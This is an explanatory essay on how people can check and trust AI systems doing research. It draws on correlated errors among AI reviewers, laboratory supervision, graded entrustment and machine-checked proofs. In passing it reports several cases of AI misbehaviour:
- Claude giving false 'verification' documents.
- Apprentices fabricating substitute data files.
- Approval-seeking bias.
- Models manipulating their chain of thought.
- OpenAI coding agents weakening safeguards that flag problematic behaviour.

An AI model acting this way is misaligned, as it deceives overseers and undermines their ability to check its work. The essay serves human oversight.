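A mentor might hope that a second checker will catch what the first one misses. Suppose that their miss rates are m₁ and m₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of errors that both miss:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, knowing that one checker missed an error says nothing about whether the other did. If ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same errors.

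When both miss rates are 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The last two columns of this table apply it to 100 results, 30 of which are wrong. The mentor accepts a result only if both checkers accept it, and both accept 63 of the 70 correct ones.

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1.2 | about 2% |
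| 0.5 | 12% | 3.6 | about 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 6 | about 9% |

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of errors get past both, so the second checker misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed. A mentor who measured each checker separately and multiplied the miss rates would expect only 4% to get past both, a third of the actual rate.

For larger panels, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics. A panel of k judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, contains about as much information as

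k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. No number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a second task with more definite answers.

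### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same developer shared somewhat more of their errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

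These models are old, but newer ones share errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Models also fail together when there are no answer options to choose from. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen would have expected a little over 2% based on how often pairs of models failed together. A mentor who has tested checkers only in pairs could therefore underestimate how often the whole panel fails. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions,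 the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%.

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies flawed questions as the cause when nearly all models agree on a "wrong" answer. If several good models reject the expected answer, the mentor should check that answer as well as the models.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The mentor asks two checkers about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both checkers accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. But the mentor will miss a shared error if both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because neither checker has contradicted itself.

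### Ten reassuring papers

Even if every experiment is sound, a mentor can go wrong by treating the results as independent. Suppose a developer initially thinks its next model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then runs ten experiments that all give reassuring results. Each experiment has a 90% chance of giving such a result if the model is safe and a 45% chance if it is unsafe, so each result doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the results are independent, the odds after all ten are 1,024 to 1, and the probability that the model is unsafe is about 0.1%.

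Now suppose all ten experiments depend on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong. If the theory is wrong, each experiment has a 90% chance of giving a reassuring result whether or not the model is safe. An unsafe model would then pass all ten about as often as a safe one.

A safe model is therefore only about five times as likely as an unsafe one to produce ten reassuring results. That puts the probability that the model is unsafe at about 17%, only a little lower than after two independent experiments. Another hundred experiments based on the same theory would hardly change that probability. An experiment that doesn't depend on the theory, or a direct test of the theory, would be far more useful.

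The calculation is easy because the example specifies the shared assumption and the chance that it is wrong. In practice, the developer may not have noticed the assumption. A reader of the paper's LessWrong summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, compares this to the models that banks used to price mortgage investments before 2008. Those models estimated how often loans would fail together using data from a period when house prices had only risen.

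### How well the objections work

One objection to the claim that AI makes hidden errors worse is that human researchers also share biases and overlook mistakes. This objection has some force. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more hidden errors in AI research, but they do not compare AI and human research on the same problem. Pfau replies that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, which would happen less if one model did most of the work.

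Kohli's figures partly support this reply. On the same sentences, a panel of ten people would be equivalent to an estimated four to six independent judges. But the estimate assumes that the ten come from a large and varied pool, and colleagues in one laboratory may think more alike. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that raters who share working conditions may also share biases, which checking whether they agree would not reveal.

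Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, challenges the premise that people are bad at judging alignment research. He thinks much of the experimental work resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This seems right for questions such as whether a training method reduced lying on a new set of tests. His view is less convincing when researchers must decide what the results imply about a much more capable model.

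#### Models from different developers

A mentor could have one company's model check the work of another company's model. This would weaken the premise about shared errors and is at least better than asking a model to check itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

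When none of the reviewing models wrote the answer, choosing them from different developers makes less difference. Gorbett and colleagues used classifiers that read 15 models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different developers.

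AI judges may also favour models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy.

Using a different method of checking may work better than using a model from a different developer. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) studied formal descriptions, written by AI models, of what a program should do. When two descriptions were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if both were in one formal language and 22% of the time if they were in two. On a second set of problems, the rates were 10% and 6%. A proof assistant or a laboratory experiment differs from a language model far more than one formal language differs from another, so checking with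 one may reduce shared errors more.

#### Better AI reviewers

AI reviewers are improving, which challenges the premise that errors will get past review. The formula shows that lower miss rates matter a lot. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of errors get past both. Halving the correlation would reduce this to 8%, but halving the miss rates instead would reduce it to 5.5%. Even if the better checkers missed exactly the same errors, only 10% would get past both.

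So the finding that better models share more errors is not a good reason to prefer worse ones. But the calculation assumes that the errors stay the same. If the apprentice improves too, its remaining errors may be harder to find, and the share that reviewers miss may not fall. Developers can measure that share on crisp tasks by testing reviewers on recent work with known errors. On fuzzy tasks where human judgment is unreliable, they have no trustworthy answers to test against. The objection is therefore strong for mathematics and programming, but much weaker for the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

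#### Correction by later work

In most fields, later research exposes many of the mistakes that reviewers missed. Experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the aether, for example, though it took decades. Bowkis and colleagues accept this point but note that correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test. For most mentors, later correction is a good answer to the argument, provided they can wait and the later researchers don't repeat the same mistake.

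It is only a partial answer for safety research. Developers can learn from the failures of today's models, which are often easy to see and not yet catastrophic. A commenter on the LessWrong summary who works on testing machines such as robots adds that engineers can list the situations a system should handle, measure how many they have tested, and turn each failure into a routine check. This makes part of the problem well defined. It does not help much if a model behaves differently when it is being tested, or if the next model can do something its predecessors could not.

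#### Trusting AI research less

Another reader objects that people will discount AI research because they know it contains mistakes. They might give a million AI papers only as much weight as a few thousand human ones. The main harm would then be wasted work, with less risk of overconfidence.

Discounting would help, but a mentor who discounts each paper separately can still be overconfident. Suppose the developer in the example with ten experiments multiplies the odds of safety by 1.5 instead of 2 for each reassuring result. It would still put the chance of an unsafe model at under 2%, when the correct figure is about 17%. To correct for a shared assumption, the developer has to discount the papers as a group.

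### Two possible remedies

Training an apprentice on people's approval won't be enough to make it reliable on tasks where they cannot reliably judge its work. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

The first is to train the apprentice on related tasks that people can check, and hope that what it learns will generalise. For example, a developer might want an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The developer could train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, whose results are already known. To do this well, the system might have to learn what makes models behave honestly.

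A system trained to predict the results of honesty tests might learn only how models behave on those tests. If the tests are a poor measure of honesty, the system could predict the results perfectly and still design bad experiments. The developer trained it on prediction because it couldn't grade experiment designs, so it can't discover the problem by grading them. It would need either a reliable theory of when training generalises or a better way to judge the designs.

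The second remedy is scalable oversight, such as debate, which could provide that better judgment by breaking a hard question into easier parts. But some parts may still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the model the developer plans to release. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but researchers don't yet know how often they do in safety research.

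Even when reviewers judge each part of the work well, they still have to combine those judgments. This is simple in a proof, where the conclusion follows if every step is correct, but a safety assessment combines probabilities whose errors may be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues consider existing methods unsuitable for such assessments because the methods don't handle these correlations well enough.

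One of several proposals is to have an AI system replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that capture what the collection shows. Researchers could score these studies by how well another AI system can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer correlations to estimate. However, if the original conclusions share a mistake, a faithful summary will repeat it.

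Irving has since helped found Resolution, a research organisation that hopes to rely more on theory. Its announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research is promising. A proof could replace many correlated experiments, but researchers would still have to judge whether its assumptions hold for a real AI system.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose measuring directly which errors get through. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would look for them with AI help. Because the first team knows where the errors are, the researchers could calculate a miss rate for each kind of error and each review method. The result would be most useful if some of the hidden errors affected several papers.

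## Trust earned in stages: what laboratory supervision offers

Scientists relied on work they could not check long before AI. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a 1983 paper on charmed particles by 99 physicists. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events in which charmed particles appeared. No one person could have done all this, and many of the physicists would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

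Hardwig, a philosopher, asks whether such an author has good reason to believe the result. Suppose Ann analysed the photographs. Ben, who helped to build the camera, cannot assess her analysis, but he has evidence that she is competent and did the work. Although this evidence is about Ann rather than charmed particles, Hardwig thinks it gives Ben a good reason to believe her result. Otherwise, he argues, most of what people in a complex society believe would be irrational, since nobody has the time or ability to gather the evidence for all of it. He leaves open whether Ben knows the result "vicariously" or whether only the team as a whole knows it.

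If Hardwig is right, a mentor can reasonably accept work without understanding it, provided the mentor has good reasons to think the apprentice did it properly. He also holds that a layperson should defer to an acknowledged expert, because only the expert can tell whether the layperson's objections are sound. But he makes an exception if the layperson has grounds to suspect the expert is biased or won't admit mistakes. A mentor often has such grounds with an AI apprentice, because its training may have rewarded it for pleasing reviewers.

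### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called this kind of trust "at least partially blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a novice can sometimes have good evidence about which of two disagreeing experts to believe, without becoming an expert. He lists five sources:

- the arguments the experts give;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal qualifications;
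- signs of interests or bias;
- the experts' track records.

A novice who cannot follow the arguments may still notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise, but warns that quick, smooth replies may show only skill in debating. Such replies are even weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which can produce a fluent answer to any objection in seconds, as Claude did when it gave Schwartz false "verification" documents.

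A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman's example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose a second AI model accepts 90% of the true claims that a first model accepts. If it also accepts 90% of the false ones, its agreement adds no evidence. If it accepts 60% of the false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.5 (0.9/0.6). If it accepts only 20%, its agreement multiplies the odds by 4.5. Since models share many of their errors, a mentor should measure both rates before treating agreement between models as evidence.

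An AI apprentice's closest equivalents to qualifications are its benchmark scores and the reports of outside evaluators. These are useful but narrow. A high score on a set of biology questions doesn't suggest, as a doctorate in biology would, that the apprentice can also keep a notebook, recognise a contaminated sample and ask for help when confused.

To show how interests can distort research, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. The conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Training an AI apprentice for approval may similarly bias it towards results its mentor will like. The apprentice's developer also has a commercial interest in the success rates it publishes, so a mentor should prefer independently measured figures.

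Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. A novice can therefore identify experts by seeing whose predictions come true. A laboratory could have an apprentice predict the results of its next 50 experiments and score the predictions a few weeks later.

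Goldman's conclusion is mixed, because novices often cannot get the evidence they need. A juror, for example, cannot look up the records of two opposing witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether a novice can reliably reach a better-justified judgment when experts conflict. A mentor is better placed than a juror, because the mentor can give the apprentice as many test tasks as time allows before relying on it.

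### What laboratories do to catch errors

Besides their general impression of a student, supervisors rely on several laboratory customs that expose particular kinds of error. Each has a rough equivalent for AI.

| Custom | Errors it addresses | Equivalent for an AI apprentice |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks and raw data | Miscalculated, altered or invented results | Software saves every command and output where the apprentice cannot edit them |
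| A second person repeats the key result | Slips and lucky outcomes peculiar to one person | Someone else starts again from the raw data without seeing the first answer |
| Group meetings | Unsuitable methods and overlooked explanations | The mentor presents the apprentice's work to colleagues |
| Authorship rules | Parts of a paper that nobody has taken responsibility for | A named person answers for each part |

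When the apprentice is an AI system, a group meeting can also show whether the mentor understands the work. The mentor has to explain it aloud and may discover that they can't. The more formal comprehension audit is based on the same idea. If the apprentice writes the slides and answers the questions, the meeting loses much of this value.

#### Jan Hendrik Schön and his co-authors

In May 2002 Bell Labs, an industrial research laboratory in the United States, set up a committee to investigate papers by the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön. The committee examined 24 allegations and found that he had committed misconduct in 16 of them (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*).

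Schön had made nearly all the devices, taken the measurements and processed the data alone. No colleague had witnessed any of the most significant physical results. He had not kept proper laboratory records, and he had deleted virtually all the raw data files, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory. No working device remained to confirm his claims, and the equipment no longer produced the exceptional results that had made many of the experiments possible. The committee therefore could not directly confirm or refute his results.

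The committee could still examine the processed data behind the graphs, which electronic drafts of many of the papers contained. It found that Schön had reused whole data sets for different materials and had used mathematical functions in place of real data. In one figure about superconductivity in a plastic, identical curves appeared several times. Schön said that some substitutions could have been honest mistakes, and that he had made others to show more convincingly behaviour he had really observed.

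The committee cleared all his co-authors of misconduct. It found it harder to judge whether they had met their professional responsibilities, because scientists had no clear, widely accepted standards for this. The co-authors had implicitly endorsed the work by putting their names on the papers. But Beasley and colleagues rejected the view that every co-author is responsible for everything, and considered each person's expertise, seniority and part in the research. They concluded that the co-authors had "in the main" met their responsibilities. They left questions open in one case because they felt unqualified to resolve them.

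The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, a German research funder, had a much stricter rule that authors are "always jointly responsible" for a publication's content. Brinkman, discussing the inquiry for the American Physical Society, considers this unworkable because someone who only supplied crystals for an experiment may have had no part in the detailed research.

A mentor who publishes an apprentice's results is in much the same position as Schön's co-authors, since someone or something else did the measurements. The committee's flexible standard is less helpful here because it divides responsibility among people, and when an AI system has done most of the work, there may be no other person to share it. A mentor who cannot answer for some part of the work should find a person who can, or say in the paper that nobody has checked that part.

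The case also shows how much a non-expert can check. A co-author with no knowledge of superconductivity could have asked to see the raw data, the notebook and a working device.

#### MIT and a paper on AI and discovery

In November 2024, a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted the paper "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" on a public site. MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked that the paper be withdrawn from the site and contacted the journal to which the student had submitted it. MIT did not disclose the outcome of its internal review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy, and did not explain what was wrong with the data.

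The paper had become prominent before any journal accepted it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the student had acknowledged in a footnote, said that researchers on AI and science had already discussed it extensively. Over time the two had developed concerns about its validity and taken them to the university. They went public because the paper, though unpublished, was affecting projections about AI and science.

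A mentor can ask about provenance, the first item in MIT's statement, without using any statistics. Before checking an apprentice's analysis, the mentor can ask where each data set came from and confirm the answer with the person or organisation that supplied it. An AI apprentice that cannot find a file might create a plausible substitute, and every calculation based on it could still be correct.

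### Granting independence one task at a time

Medical schools have to let students treat patients before anyone can be sure the students are ready. Many now use entrustment, an approach developed by the medical educator Olle ten Cate. A supervisor watches a trainee do a particular task, then decides how much supervision the trainee needs for that task.

The decision also depends on the patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior student taking a medical history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might stay out of the room and listen to the student's report afterwards. If the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, the supervisor might want to be present.

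A version for radiation technologists in Taiwan, described in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, divides supervision finely enough to adapt to research:

| Level | Trainee | AI apprentice, for one kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only watches | Suggests an analysis but does not run it |
| 2 | Works with the supervisor, or with the supervisor standing by | Runs each step once the mentor approves it |
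| 3a | Works alone, and the supervisor checks everything | The mentor checks every result |
| 3b | Works alone, and the supervisor checks key items | The mentor checks key results and a random sample of the rest |
| 3c | Works alone, and the supervisor checks key items if needed | The mentor checks results that look unusual |
| 4 | Works independently | The mentor accepts results without routine checks |
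| 5 | Can teach others | Supervises other AI agents |

Ratings like these should rest on observation. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors filled in the scale only after saying whether they had directly observed the student caring for patients. A mentor who has read only an apprentice's final reports has not directly observed its work.

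#### OpenAI's success rates by task

OpenAI's estimates show why a mentor should grant independence separately for each kind of task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company's agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems between 1 August and 18 October 2026, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. A mentor who knew only the overall average would supervise the monitoring too closely or the coding too loosely.

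The figures also go out of date quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise may not measure ability alone. Any mentor's records could have this problem. If the mentor hands over harder tasks as trust grows, the success rate may stay the same or fall even if the apprentice is improving.

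An AI agent can be useful even when it needs help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in an earlier OpenAI study, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. On the medical scale, those agents were useful at level 2 but not ready for level 4.

A low success rate may be tolerable if failures are easy to notice. Suppose an apprentice does 100 coding tasks and 100 monitoring tasks with OpenAI's success rates. It fails at 75 of the coding tasks, but automatic tests expose 72 of those failures, so only 3 go unnoticed. It fails at only 21 of the monitoring tasks, but a missed warning leaves little trace, so the mentor notices 11 and misses the other 10. In this example, the mentor has more reason to worry about monitoring, even though the apprentice is much better at it.

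Supervisors have no formula for deciding when to move a trainee up a level. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* notes that medicine has no gold standard for the decision. A mentor does have an advantage over a medical supervisor, because an AI apprentice can produce hundreds of results to sample from.

### How many results to check

Suppose an apprentice gets a share e of its results wrong, and the mentor checks n of them at random. If the errors are independent and the mentor recognises every one, the chance of finding no errors is

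(1 − e)ⁿ.

If 5% of an apprentice's results contain errors, a mentor who checks 20 of them has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finding no errors. A clean sample of 20 is therefore weak evidence that the apprentice is reliable. The mentor would need to check 59 results to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

Suppose the mentor checks 100 results and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 3%, this would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The mentor can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After n clean checks, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, unless n is small, so showing that an apprentice errs less than 1% of the time takes about 300 clean checks.

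If referees had picked 100 of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts at random and found them all correct, about 20 of the other 622 could still have been wrong. A mentor can use sampling to judge how far to trust a batch of work, but not to identify which of the unread papers contain errors.

The limit is higher if the mentor sometimes fails to recognise an error. If the mentor misses 40% of errors, a clean sample of 100 puts the limit at nearly 5% instead of 3%. The calculation also requires a random sample, so it doesn't apply if the apprentice chooses which results to show or the mentor checks only the quick ones.

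Once the apprentice has a good record on some task, the mentor can check less of its work. A mentor who checks one result in five will, on average, miss four errors for each one caught, whatever the error rate. If the mentor checks one in twenty, that rises to nineteen. The right checking rate depends on how much damage those errors would do before the mentor catches one. When the mentor finds an error, it makes sense to check all the recent work of the same kind.

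### Where the comparison with a trainee breaks down

A student who invents data risks their career. Philosophers usually hold that scientists can rely on each other partly because cheating is against their own interests. *Moral trust & scientific collaboration* argues that this account is incomplete because scientists also trust their colleagues to act from moral concern for them. Neither reason for trust applies easily to an AI apprentice. It has no career to lose, and a mentor has little way of knowing whether anything like moral concern guides its work. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but may never hear about a bad analysis in a single laboratory.

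A supervisor also expects a student to learn from correction. Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence* describes how the physicist David Shih supervised Claude on a project to simplify the long equations of particle physics. Claude quickly did all the hands-on work a student would normally do, but it sometimes repeated the same errors, so Shih had to supervise it carefully. A mentor should not assume that an apprentice will stop making a mistake because it has apologised for it.

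The developer may replace the model between one project and the next. The new model is probably better on average, but it may fail in ways that the old model's record doesn't show. As a precaution, the mentor can keep about 60 past tasks with known, unpublished answers and give them to each new model. If the model gets all of them right, its error rate on tasks like these is probably below 5%. Until it passes this test, the mentor should go back to checking everything that matters.

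The hardest problem is that a mentor can build a record only on work that somebody can check. Kosmos, for example, was much less reliable when it combined its analyses with the literature, so a mentor who had checked only the analyses would have trusted its broader conclusions far too much. Medical supervisors also extrapolate, from how a trainee handles a cough to how they would handle chest pain, but they have long experience of which skills go together in people. The gap between 79% and 25% in OpenAI's figures suggests that such experience is a poor guide to AI. A mentor can reduce the problem by asking for predictions that can be checked later, such as which of 20 research ideas will work, and keeping the answers until the results are in. This takes time, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

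Copies of one model also share faults, whereas the students in a laboratory make somewhat different mistakes. Shared faults can make a record look longer than it is. Suppose the 100 clean results come from ten projects with ten results each, and any fault spoils either all of a project's results or none of them. The mentor has then made only ten independent checks, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3% to about 26%. But a mentor who finds a fault in one copy's work knows what to look for in the work of all the others.

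### A full record that someone can rerun

An AI apprentice is much easier to supervise than a person in one respect, because a laboratory can save every command it runs, every file it changes and every output it gets. Anyone with the data and enough computing power can then rerun the analysis. The Bell Labs committee, by contrast, had no raw data and no working device to examine.

A mentor can also test an AI apprentice in ways that would be impractical with a student, who would remember earlier attempts at the same task. The mentor could give the same data to 20 fresh copies of the apprentice, none of which has seen the others' work. If 12 find that a drug helps and 8 find that it doesn't, the conclusion probably depends on arbitrary choices in the analysis. The mentor could also plant an error in the data, such as a column in the wrong units, and count how many copies notice.

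The record of what an apprentice did is better evidence than its explanation of why. Developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their chain of thought, which makes it less reliable as evidence of their intentions (Fortune, 2026). A mentor who wants to know whether an apprentice left out inconvenient data should compare the raw file with the file it analysed rather than rely on its written reasoning.

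The apprentice must also be unable to alter the record. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Few mentors will have time to read a complete log, but they can choose several numbers at random from the final paper and trace each back to the raw data. If the apprentice doesn't know which numbers the mentor will choose, it has to keep good records for all of them.

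## Whether a mentor must understand what is accepted

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean, without a paper. He had found the proof with Claude, and *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) explains that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around it. The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

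At that point anyone who trusted the checks knew that the hypothesis was true, but nobody had written out the argument for human readers. So people can know that a result is right without understanding why. Someone answerable for a result has to defend it, and correct or withdraw it if it fails, which is different from either knowing that it is right or understanding why. Alpöge was answerable for a proof whose background he was still learning.

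### Three objections to automated proof

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work. Nobody does this with a computer's verification of a program, which is long and unreadable, so the three thought it could never earn the same belief. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out that they argued mechanical checking isn't what makes mathematics trustworthy, but never said it fails.

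DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), in response to OpenAI's October release. They object to automated proof on three grounds, which they call specification, regress and utility.

The specification objection is that somebody has to check whether the formal definitions match what mathematicians mean. Euler's formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cubical hollow sealed inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = 4. Euler had assumed that his solids were convex and had no holes, and mathematicians took another hundred years to work out a definition that excludes such cases.

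This objection bears directly on correctness. A mentor can leave every step of the proof to a kernel, but to meet the objection they must understand the statement or rely on someone who does. *Verification abundance* adds that more software cannot remove this need. A second formal text can explain the first, but eventually a person has to judge, unaided, that some formal text means what they intended.

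The regress objection is that people wrote the software that checks the proof, and it depends on a compiler and an operating system that could also be faulty. This objection concerns correctness too, and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows that the danger is real. But DeMillo and Lipton overstate it. They say that a mathematician must trust the language model that wrote the proof, which isn't necessary once a kernel has checked the proof. They also predict that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but Lean had already accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

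Human readers can miss errors too. Fukui recalls that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after publication. The error had gone unnoticed because nobody checks a trusted author's hardest technical arguments in detail. In 1983, mathematicians announced that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one case remained unproved until 2004, when two mathematicians settled it with a proof of more than 1,200 pages.

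In their utility objection, DeMillo and Lipton grant correctness by assuming that the definitions are right and the kernel is perfect. They argue that an unreadable proof would still show only that the theorem is true. If a graduate student cannot learn a new way of thinking from it, they consider its utility "effectively zero".

It also goes too far, because people can use a theorem without its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers that always works if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later showed that testing a number n requires trying only the whole numbers up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 if n has 100 digits. Alpöge's release includes the generalised form, so a programmer can now rely on this test without reading the proof. Other proven tests already existed, so the gain is small. DeMillo and Lipton reply to such examples that nobody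 systematically goes through the literature deleting the word "if", but someone who needs one such theorem can remove the condition from that theorem alone.

Fukui concludes that the 1979 argument was right that acceptance is social, but wrong about where the social process would end up. Mathematicians now do much of it before the proof, when they decide what the formal statement should be, and after the proof, when they try to understand why the theorem is true.

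### What understanding adds

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that theorems are only part of this. His example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof, and Thurston thought this was mainly because they wanted to know why the theorem was true, not because they doubted the proof was correct.

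Thurston also shows that understanding is usually partial. One can think of a derivative as the slope of a tangent, as a rate of change, or as the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point. Someone who knows only the first can calculate correctly but still not see how to use derivatives in a problem about speed.

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it almost always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. The medallists fear that companies will produce solutions too quickly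 for this to happen.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can use. Until recently, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without grasping the main ideas, so the two usually came together. A logical proof is no longer a reliable sign of an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians need both. An intelligible argument with gaps also causes trouble, because others can't rely on the result and would get little credit for completing the proof.

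Not every mathematician ranks understanding first. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of colleagues, from those who solve problems to gain understanding, to those who seek understanding because it helps them solve problems. He doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong.

One practical reason for mentors to want to understand what they accept is that they have to choose the next task. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says that one of his best theorems was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding those definitions, which other mathematicians later built on in a 700-page book. If an apprentice had returned only a verified theorem, its mentor might not have known what to assign next.

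### Accepting a result before understanding it

People often rely on results they cannot prove or explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Thurston himself recalls learning as a graduate student that he could cite a generally accepted theorem without reading the full paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that building on machine-checked proofs is no different. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and no individual can fully understand the classification of finite simple groups.

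The comparison works well for a theorem that several kernels have checked, but less well for an apprentice's new data analysis. Doctors could trust aspirin because millions of patients had taken it, and a mathematician who cites an old theorem relies on colleagues who have read the proof or used the result. A new analysis has no such history, so the mentor needs other evidence that it is right.

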